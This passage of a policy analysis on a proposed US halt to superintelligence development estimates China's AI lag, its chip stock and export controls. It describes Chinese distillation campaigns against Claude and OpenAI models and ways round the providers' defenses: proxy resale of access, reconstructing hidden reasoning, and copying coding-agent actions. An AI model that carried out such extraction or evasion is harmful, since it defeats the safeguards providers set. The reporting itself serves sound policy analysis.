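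A company that tried to leave the United States would need tens of thousands of chips abroad and the power to run them. It would also have to persuade its researchers to move and, if Congress closed the American market to it, give up its American customers. Few companies could do this during a six-month pause. If the pause had no end date, investors would have more reason to fund the move, and researchers could resign and join a developer already abroad.

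Foreign developers are harder for Congress to reach, since some may have little US business to lose. Sanders and Casar want the US government to pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built elsewhere, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The controls would be less effective against developers that already have enough chips than against those that still need to buy American ones.

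## How far China trails, and how much it learns from American models

Congress could stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training new models, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. How soon a Chinese company took the lead after a US halt would depend on how far behind it started and how fast it could progress without new American models to learn from. Researchers have measured the gap fairly well but have only rough estimates of how fast Chinese companies would progress on their own.

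### Measuring the gap

The average gap of seven months comes from Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same level. Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 7.4-point difference equaled a little over six months of progress.

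Newer estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison that puts GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Moonshot AI claims that its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is comparable to the best American models. But a joint US-UK government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, Chris McGuire says in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In June, David Sacks estimated the gap at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

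The 2.7 percent gap that Qi cites, from Stanford University's AI Index, looks like an exception. Elbaum (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the gap was 17 percent in 2023. The 2.7 percent figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the March 2026 scores as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model. If Arena's scores work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

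Expressing that lead as a percentage makes little sense because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent without changing the result of any comparison. People asking everyday questions may also have trouble telling a very good answer from a slightly better one. Two models can therefore be close on Arena while one is many months ahead at long programming tasks.

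Epoch's figure probably understates the American lead, because it uses public release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk writer adds an estimated two months to allow for this, which would make the lead about nine months.

The lead may also have grown this autumn. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Part of that difference arises because the index recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months if American companies make their models harder to copy. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

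### What a follower gets from the leader

Distillation is the best-known way to learn from a stronger model. A developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, many questions, then trains its own model, the student, on the answers and as much of the teacher's reasoning as the developer can get.

American companies have nearly exhausted the text on the internet and rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, which involves many failed attempts. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, they spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Copying their models saves a lot of compute because a student model can learn from the successful attempts without repeating all the failures.

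Distillation still requires chips. The student's ability depends on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can collect and how much compute the developer has to train it, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, add that a student much smaller than its teacher gains less.

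ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, because a follower gains in several other ways:

- **Proven ideas.** Researchers talk, change jobs and read one another's papers. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed.
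- **Cheaper training material.** Leading laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. Sellers often offer the same material to others months later for much less.
- **Theft.** Spies can take research secrets as well as weights. Fist and colleagues write that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state-backed groups from stealing weights.

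During a US halt, the flow of new ideas to China would gradually stop as American research slowed, and sellers would have less reason to create new training material. Chinese companies could keep distilling existing models until their own approached the same level. A Chinese company that stole a model would not learn from it how to build a better one.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, according to Senate testimony by Toner (2026), who leads a technology policy center at Georgetown University. One of them, MiniMax, accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges. CNAS (2026) quotes an April White House memorandum that described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China.

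Anthropic disclosed far larger numbers in September. It said five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including over 151 million collected by Alibaba. These counts don't show how much any model improved, because a long programming session produces many messages and Anthropic doesn't know how many a company later used for training. Anthropic also has an interest in tighter rules on its Chinese competitors. According to Heffernan, China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot, including distillation, entirely unfounded.

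Not every Chinese laboratory distills other companies' models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose writer visited most of the leading laboratories, objects to treating distillation as something the whole country does. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, barred his AI division from the practice. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he argued copying Claude might keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If ByteDance keeps pace with its Chinese rivals under this rule, that would suggest distillation matters less than American companies claim.

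Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use software to spot attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that users send back. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation. The company says early evidence shows a 90 to 99 percent cut in the data distillers collect, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of the company's defenses in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against the original GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

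Both results come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. Even if its figures are right, a 90 percent cut from 180 million messages, the low end of its range, would leave 18 million, more than the February total. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.8 million. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. A gray market in China resells access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some resellers also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

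Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When Claude works as a programming agent, it has to send the customer's computer instructions about which files to edit and which tests to run, so the customer sees every action even if the reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can run the finished code to check whether it works, keep the successful examples, and then continue with its own reinforcement learning. MiniMax's campaign focused on programming agents, and Alibaba's targeted software engineering and long tasks.

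That gap in the defenses matters because AI research is largely programming. So the skills Chinese companies can copy most easily are the ones they would need to make progress on their own after an American halt.

### The 13-month estimate

The most influential estimate of how much distillation helps China comes from the Institute for Progress. It estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage gives the US a 13-month lead, and that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The 13-month figure already accounts for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is consistent with the institute's figures, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings of compute and half the lead corresponds to two.

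The 13 months are plausible. Suppose that the largest training runs use four times as much compute each year, and that methods improve at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the time it takes to grow 16-fold is

ln 16 / ln 12 ≈ 1.12 years, or about 13 months

China's lag would be 16 months if effective compute grew eightfold a year and 11 months if it grew twentyfold. This assumes that both sides have equally good methods. If Chinese laboratories depend on American ideas, their lag without American help would be longer.

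The evidence for the 6.5 months is weaker. The institute calibrated its estimate against scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. The Hindustan Times describes one DeepSeek experiment in which training a small model on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 percent to 45.8 percent. But DeepSeek was copying its own model and had access to all its reasoning. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how closely a large model can approach Claude when its developer sees only part of Claude's reasoning.

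Subtracting 6.5 from 13 gives almost exactly the gap that researchers observe, but this is not independent confirmation. Heffernan reports that the institute worked from Epoch's index, which is also a main source for the observed gap. The match also disappears under other reasonable assumptions:

| Assumption | Lead from compute alone | Actual lead | Left for distillation to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
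| The institute's figures | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Two months added for held-back models | 13 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| Compute ratio of 5 to 1 | 7.5 months | 7 months | Half a month |

The 5 to 1 ratio comes from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which uses it to explain an American lead of only three to six months. The paper notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. This ratio compares countries, while the institute's compares top laboratories, so the last row is probably too low.

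In their August report for the institute, Fist and colleagues had given different figures. They estimated a compute advantage of about tenfold and a resulting lead of about eight months, and said that countering distillation could add about seven more, "per a US industry estimate". That implies a lead of about 15 months without distillation, from a smaller compute advantage than the later calculation uses. Saif Khan told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, which agrees with the institute's estimate, but he co-wrote the report, so this isn't independent confirmation. Distillation is probably worth several months to China, though it's unclear from the evidence whether that means four months or seven.

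### Whether efficiency explains it

China's lag may also be small because its engineers do more with fewer chips. If that were the main reason, a US halt would hardly slow them. DeepSeek has made important efficiency improvements, including a method that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Kimi K3 topped one of Arena's coding leaderboards, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 was the first model to suggest that Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models".

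However, a follower looks efficient partly because it builds its models later. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a company that reproduces a seven-month-old model needs only about half the original compute. An American company that reproduced the same model at that point would save just as much compute.

The saving could be much larger. The essay *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to reproduce known capabilities may fall by a factor of about 60 each year, or 11 over seven months. One critic replies that this result depends heavily on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Musk's Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with so much compute that almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. Even with the lower estimate, the compute needed to match an old model is a poor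 guide to how much a company would need to build something new.

There is little sign of a general Chinese advantage beyond this. Astral Codex Ten found no strong evidence of one in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2. K2's successor, Kimi K3, is better evidence, but people's preferences on Arena reveal little about how Moonshot built it, and the White House accuses the company of using data illicitly obtained from American laboratories.

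### How long the lead would last in a halt

If American companies stopped improving their models altogether, a simple sum would give the time until China drew level:

time to parity = lead ÷ follower's relative speed

A relative speed of 1 means that Chinese developers keep advancing as fast as they do now. The table gives the result in months.

| Lead when the halt begins | Full speed | Three-quarters speed | Half speed |
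|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 months | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 9 months | 9 | 12 | 18 |

Bessent and Johnson's argument assumes the "full speed" column. Half speed is a reasonable guess if Chinese companies depend heavily on American work, but nobody has measured it. Chinese companies might slow only a little at the start of a halt, because they could still distill the most recent American models. They would slow more as they approached the frontier, which is why Gan's follower, starting six months behind, needs 12 months to catch up.

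The Institute for Progress estimate gives a similar answer. If Chinese companies would be 13 months behind without distillation, they would need about 13 months at their normal rate to reach today's frontier on their own. Distillation could bring them close to it sooner. But the estimates all start from roughly the same observed gap, so their agreement is not strong evidence.

A lag also measures how long ago American companies reached China's present level, and China may need more or less time than that to reach the current American level. As scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the important measure is how long one country takes to develop the same capabilities as the other. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, a group that includes most leading Chinese models, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026,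 with a gap of 8 index points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. An open model may match an American model that is only four months old after a much better one has already come out.

American companies made that progress with far more chips than Chinese companies have, which is a reason to expect China to take longer. But Chinese developers could speed up if their models became good enough to do much of the research. The calculation also covers only the time until they catch up. Zhang's warning suggests that moving ahead could be harder for companies that have mostly followed others, and there is hardly any evidence about how fast they would do it.

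Washington could make the US lead last longer by widening it before a halt. Anthropic, an interested party, claims that closing chip loopholes and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If China advanced at half speed during the halt, it would take two years to close a 12-month lead. But American models would keep improving while Washington waited for the lead to grow.

### Slower research and later releases

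China would catch up more slowly if American companies reduced their pace instead of stopping. By ChinaTalk's figures, halving research compute would shorten the American lead by about three months. The loss would stay at that level only if the permitted amount of compute then grew along with China's. Under a fixed cap, the United States would lose roughly another three months every time Chinese laboratories doubled their compute, so a cap that seemed acceptable in its first year could use up the whole lead by the third.

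Delaying public releases would use up less of the lead, because American companies would keep improving their models in private. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen, since Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and already hold models back for two months, so the public sees a gap of seven. If they waited another six months before each release, the public would see a gap of only one month, even if the true gap stayed at nine.

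| How Chinese companies respond | Gap the public sees | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| They keep advancing at the same speed | 1 month | 9 months |
| They remain seven months behind the latest public American model | 7 months | 15 months |

The result would probably fall between these. In either case, the public figures would understate the American lead by eight months. If Chinese companies kept up their speed, newspapers would report that China had nearly caught up, and Congress might abandon the delays even though the true lead hadn't changed. Government testers with access to unreleased models could correct that impression.

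The benefit also depends on keeping the unreleased models secure. Stealing one would bypass the delay completely, and the longer companies held models back, the further ahead of public models a stolen one would be. Companies would also lose some sales by waiting, though ChinaTalk does not expect all of that money to go to Chinese competitors.

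## How many AI chips China already has

Chinese companies would need both chips and know-how to overtake US companies during a pause, and they could start with the chips they already have. At the end of 2025, mainland China probably held AI chips with the processing power of about 1.8 million H100s, and Chinese companies rented perhaps another million abroad. Nobody has counted these chips directly. The fullest estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for ChinaTalk, adds up four sources.

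| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

### Chips that China bought, made and smuggled

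Legal purchases are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Chinese companies bought roughly 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the US restricted that chip in October 2022. Nvidia then slowed the connections between chips to stay within the limits, and sold about 237,000 of the resulting A800s and H800s in a year. After a second round of restrictions, it designed the H20 and sold about 1.5 million before April 2025. Most of China's legally bought chips are therefore H20s, but they add only 224,000 H100-equivalents, less than twice as much as 116,000 H800s.

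Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that China made itself. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with about 70,000. The number of Ascends is fairly well established, since Zakaria's figure of 1.25 million is close to the 1.3 million that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts for 2024 and 2025. The chips' performance is less certain, because Zakaria doubts that Chinese chips always reach the peak speed their makers advertise.

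Smuggling estimates have to allow for schemes that nobody has discovered. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Zakaria built on that estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and adds up the results. His median for 2025 was 312,000 H100-equivalents, up from 240,000 before he learned of one more smuggling case.

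Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) arrives at a higher total, 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates:

- **Diversion.** Prosecutors and journalists have described schemes involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that they have probably found around a quarter of the trade, though the share could be as low as 10 percent or as high as 80. It also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. This gives about 530,000.
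- **Resale.** Epoch multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who do without a middleman. This gives about 700,000.

Almost 90 percent of the documented diversion comes from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. If Megaspeed could account for the rest, the diversion estimate would fall considerably.

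Trade records provide some separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though some may be chips that prosecutors have already described.

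Zakaria estimates that smugglers moved 378,000 chips and Epoch estimates 466,000, but they differ more on which chips were smuggled. Epoch assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the generation after the H100. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

### Chips rented in other countries

Renting is the least certain of the four sources. The largest unknown in Zakaria's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. He asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

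In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated a range. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and removed the chips that owners don't rent out or that American laboratories already use, leaving about 9 million that Chinese companies could in principle have rented. Reported deals add up to about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably near this lower number.

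Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But these delays would hardly matter if the whole run took place in one foreign data center. A reader of his article made a similar objection and suggested that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

Still, rented chips are the ones China could rely on least during a US pause. Washington could order American owners to cut off their Chinese customers, and foreign owners who want more American chips would have a strong reason to do the same. If China planned to continue after a US halt, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents on the mainland would be a better measure of what it could count on.

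### Licensed chips waiting in Hong Kong

These counts mostly stop at the end of 2025. The United States has since licensed sales of the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to House committee figures in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*.

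Most of these H200s have not reached mainland China, because Beijing also has to approve them and wants companies to use Chinese chips where they can. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

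If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing could increase the mainland's stock by a third by approving imports. But that figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. CNA's source said that an eight-chip H200 server now costs about $900,000 in the mainland, three times its price a year earlier. At the earlier price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost more than $22 billion. Nvidia may have sold some in earlier quarters, but the true number could be much smaller than 600,000.

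### Dies and memory in storage

Huawei has also stored chip parts. The main one is the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip has one die, and the more powerful 910C has two. In 2024 Huawei used shell companies to obtain about 3 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, despite US rules against supplying Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* attributes this estimate to SemiAnalysis and the analyst Lennart Heim.

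Most of those dies are probably inside the Ascend chips already counted. By Zakaria's figures, Huawei had made 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which needed 1.9 million dies. Even if all of those dies came from TSMC, 1.1 million would be left, enough for 550,000 more 910Cs, or about 420,000 H100-equivalents. But Huawei was using almost 1.5 million dies a year by 2025, so the remainder would have lasted only about nine months into 2026.

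SemiAnalysis expected the supply of dies to run out sooner. Ruining some during assembly would have used it up faster, though dies from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have made it last longer. On balance, there is unlikely to be much left.

Any leftover dies would also need high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Chinese companies stocked up on foreign memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI regards memory as Huawei's main constraint in 2026, so the company probably no longer has a large stockpile. Huawei could have dies waiting for memory, but these would not help it soon after a US halt began.

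### How the totals fit together

Epoch AI's best-known figure sounds far lower than ChinaTalk's. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is a little over 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. The figure covers only legal purchases of Nvidia and AMD chips, plus Huawei's chips, so it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers.

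Zakaria's estimates for the same three suppliers add up to 1.16 million, or 5.8 percent, so the two sources agree closely. The rest of the difference comes from what he adds:

| Chips included | Running total, in H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia and AMD chips, and Huawei's | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese makers' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
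| Chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data at the end of April 2026, so its later totals are higher. Epoch separately estimates, from customs records and Chinese production, that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. That ratio of about seven to one is a little below Parrack's nine to one. Counting rented chips as China's would lower it to about five to one.

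An official Chinese figure supports this. China had 1.59 million petaFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to a government speech cited in a comment under Zakaria's article. One petaFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP per second, the speed of one H100, so that capacity would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the officials used the same numerical precision.

A second ChinaTalk count also reaches 2.8 million, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Nick Corvino, working separately from Zakaria, estimated how much computing China needs. He calculated that chatbots, business software, surveillance and other inference kept 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips serving customers are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so that work requires 431,000. Training added 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 percent of China's whole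 fleet is in use at any moment, which brought the total to 2.8 million.

The result depends almost entirely on the 20 percent figure. It would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. The calculation also appears to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. By Corvino's estimate, training keeps only about 34,000 H100-equivalents busy on average over a year, which brings the total working at any moment to about 271,000. Dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million. His count is more useful for showing how little of China's computing goes to training.

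### What the stock could train

A Chinese developer running 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in 145 days. Figures for the frontier models of 2026 are unpublished, so the last two columns of this table are guesses at what those models, or the next ones, might require.

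| H100-equivalents in use | Days to reach 5 × 10^26 | Days to reach 2 × 10^27 | Days to reach 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 | 579 | 1,447 |
| 300,000 | 48 | 193 | 482 |
| 1 million | 14 | 58 | 145 |

China has enough chips in total for the bottom row, but it could not put most of them into one training run. The H20s are slow at arithmetic and much better at inference than training. Many other chips are serving customers, whom companies would have to turn away to free the chips for training. Ascends can train models, but Chinese developers often prefer not to train on them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of a newer Ascend model in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026).

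China legally bought about 217,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia's faster chips (A100s, A800s and H800s). Smuggled chips raise the total to 670,000 by Zakaria's estimate or 880,000 by Epoch's, so more than two-thirds of the hardware best suited to training is smuggled. Smugglers often sell by the dozen or the hundred, and Nvidia won't service smuggled chips. Gathering 300,000 chips in one place would mean taking them from many different owners.

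Chinese developers have used at least some restricted chips for frontier work. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells abroad, so the patterns don't show that the chips were smuggled.

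Some Chinese sites are already about the right size for the top row. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with Huawei chips equivalent to an estimated 123,000 H100s. Its operator says it handles training. Huawei's own site at Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which alone has roughly as much as all the legal Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips China had at the end of 2025.

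Corvino estimates that all Chinese training and related research uses about 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year. At 40 percent of peak speed, that is 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the largest single training run estimated by September 2025, and it is divided among some 20 organizations. He scaled the estimate up from DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model, so it may well be too low for 2026. Still, the 128,000 H100-equivalents he assigns to training could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in less than four months if China changed its priorities and used them all for one model.

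### Why a fixed stock matters more in a pause

A race makes any fixed stock of chips less valuable. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued and China got no new chips, its 1.8 million H100-equivalents would fall from 9 percent of the world's stock to under 4 percent in a year. China's share could shrink in the same way during a pause, but the frontier would not become any harder to reach.

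Suppose that the largest training run today takes *F* FLOP and that a fixed stock of chips can perform *K* FLOP a year. In a pause, the stock reaches the frontier after *F*/*K* years, however small *K* is. In a race where the largest run quadruples every year, the stock catches up only if, at some time *t* in years,

K × t ≥ F × 4^t

The left side grows steadily while the right side grows faster and faster, so a small stock never gets there. The best chance comes at *t* = 1/ln 4, or about 0.72 years, when the condition becomes

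K ≥ e × ln 4 × F ≈ 3.8F

A stock of chips must therefore be able to match today's largest training run within about 97 days, or it will never catch up while the frontier keeps advancing. If that run used *F* = 2 × 10^27 FLOP, this takes about 600,000 H100-equivalents. A developer with 300,000 would never catch up without a pause, but would do so after 193 days of one. A developer with 100,000 would need a pause of 579 days.

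Better methods would shorten these times. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents that waited a year before starting could then finish in 193 days instead of 579. In a race, the leader would use better methods too, so they would not help the follower catch up.

The calculation understates how hard it would be to catch up. It includes only the final training run, and if experiments and failed attempts took twice as much compute as that run, every estimated time would triple. Chips also wear out, and Zakaria did not subtract those that have already failed. The estimates are for matching today's largest model, and training one with four times as much compute would take four times as long.

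Even so, the argument weakens the case for relying on chip restrictions during a US halt. Cutting off new supply can keep China behind while the frontier advances, but in a pause China could reach the frontier with chips it already has. This matters less in a shorter pause. On these figures, a six-month halt would end just before a developer with 300,000 H100-equivalents could reach 2 × 10^27 FLOP, while a two-year halt would give a developer with 100,000 enough time to reach it.

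A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 6 percent of mainland China's stock. The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone is 13 times the size of that cluster. Under an agreement with China that relied on today's estimates, several such clusters could go unnoticed, even if nobody tried to hide them.

### Whether China is keeping a reserve

There is no public evidence that China has set chips aside for a pause, though a government that expected one might do so. In the clearest case of hoarding, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent gathered about 1 million H20s, a year's supply, because they expected a US ban, according to Klotz in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*. They needed the chips for commercial services such as DeepSeek's model inside Tencent's WeChat app. A million H20s are equivalent to only about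 150,000 H100s and are poorly suited to training.

The chips in Hong Kong look more like a reserve, but Beijing has kept them out of the mainland to support its own chipmakers. Corvino's assumption that 80 percent of Chinese chips are idle could also suggest a reserve, but he explains it mainly by chips in transit, new clusters that are still starting up, and training machines between runs. The tripling of H200 server prices suggests that Chinese companies are short of good chips, which would be odd if many were sitting unused.

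The Chinese military may have its own supply. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a university Washington had blacklisted, and which is closely linked to the People's Liberation Army, acquired H200s in October. This shows the military's partners can get restricted chips, but not that anyone is stockpiling them. A secret stockpile could still exist, since the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on verified Chinese systems give only a lower bound.

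Keeping a large reserve of chips would be expensive because newer chips quickly outperform stored ones. But if the US announced a pause or a ban on chip sales months in advance, Chinese companies would probably buy as many chips as they could beforehand, as they did with the H20.

### Chips in other countries

If 72 percent of AI compute is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, about 18 percent is in other countries. That is more than China's share, but it is divided among many countries, and American cloud companies own some of it. It also includes data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere that rent to Chinese companies, so adding all of it to China's 2.8 million would count those chips twice.

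A company outside China, for example in the Gulf or Europe, with a fixed stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could also get closer to the frontier while a pause kept it from advancing, if it had researchers who knew how. Most such companies would depend on American chips or cloud services, so the US government would have more influence over them than over chips already in mainland China.

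## Whether export controls can limit China's new supply of chips

Washington can do little about AI chips already in mainland China, but it has some influence over how many more China gets. New chips come from Nvidia and AMD, from smugglers and from China's own factories, and Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. US export controls now restrict all four sources. In 2026, though, most of the Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong had Washington's approval, and Beijing kept them out of the mainland.

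### From lithography machine to finished chip

A chip designer such as Nvidia or Huawei sends its plans to a factory, which prints them on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. The printing, called lithography, uses light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light. A factory can still make fairly small features with a DUV machine by printing each layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and adds to the risk that the patterns won't line up.

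Between printings, other machines deposit material on the wafer and etch parts of it away. After several months the factory cuts the wafer into dies, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a memory company makes by stacking eight or more memory dies and wiring them together vertically. In the last step, called packaging, the processor dies and HBM stacks go side by side on a common base.

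| Step | Leading firms outside China | Chinese firms | China's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Shanghai Aishengna | No EUV machines |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Several smaller suppliers | Still buys most machines abroad |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC | Low yields |
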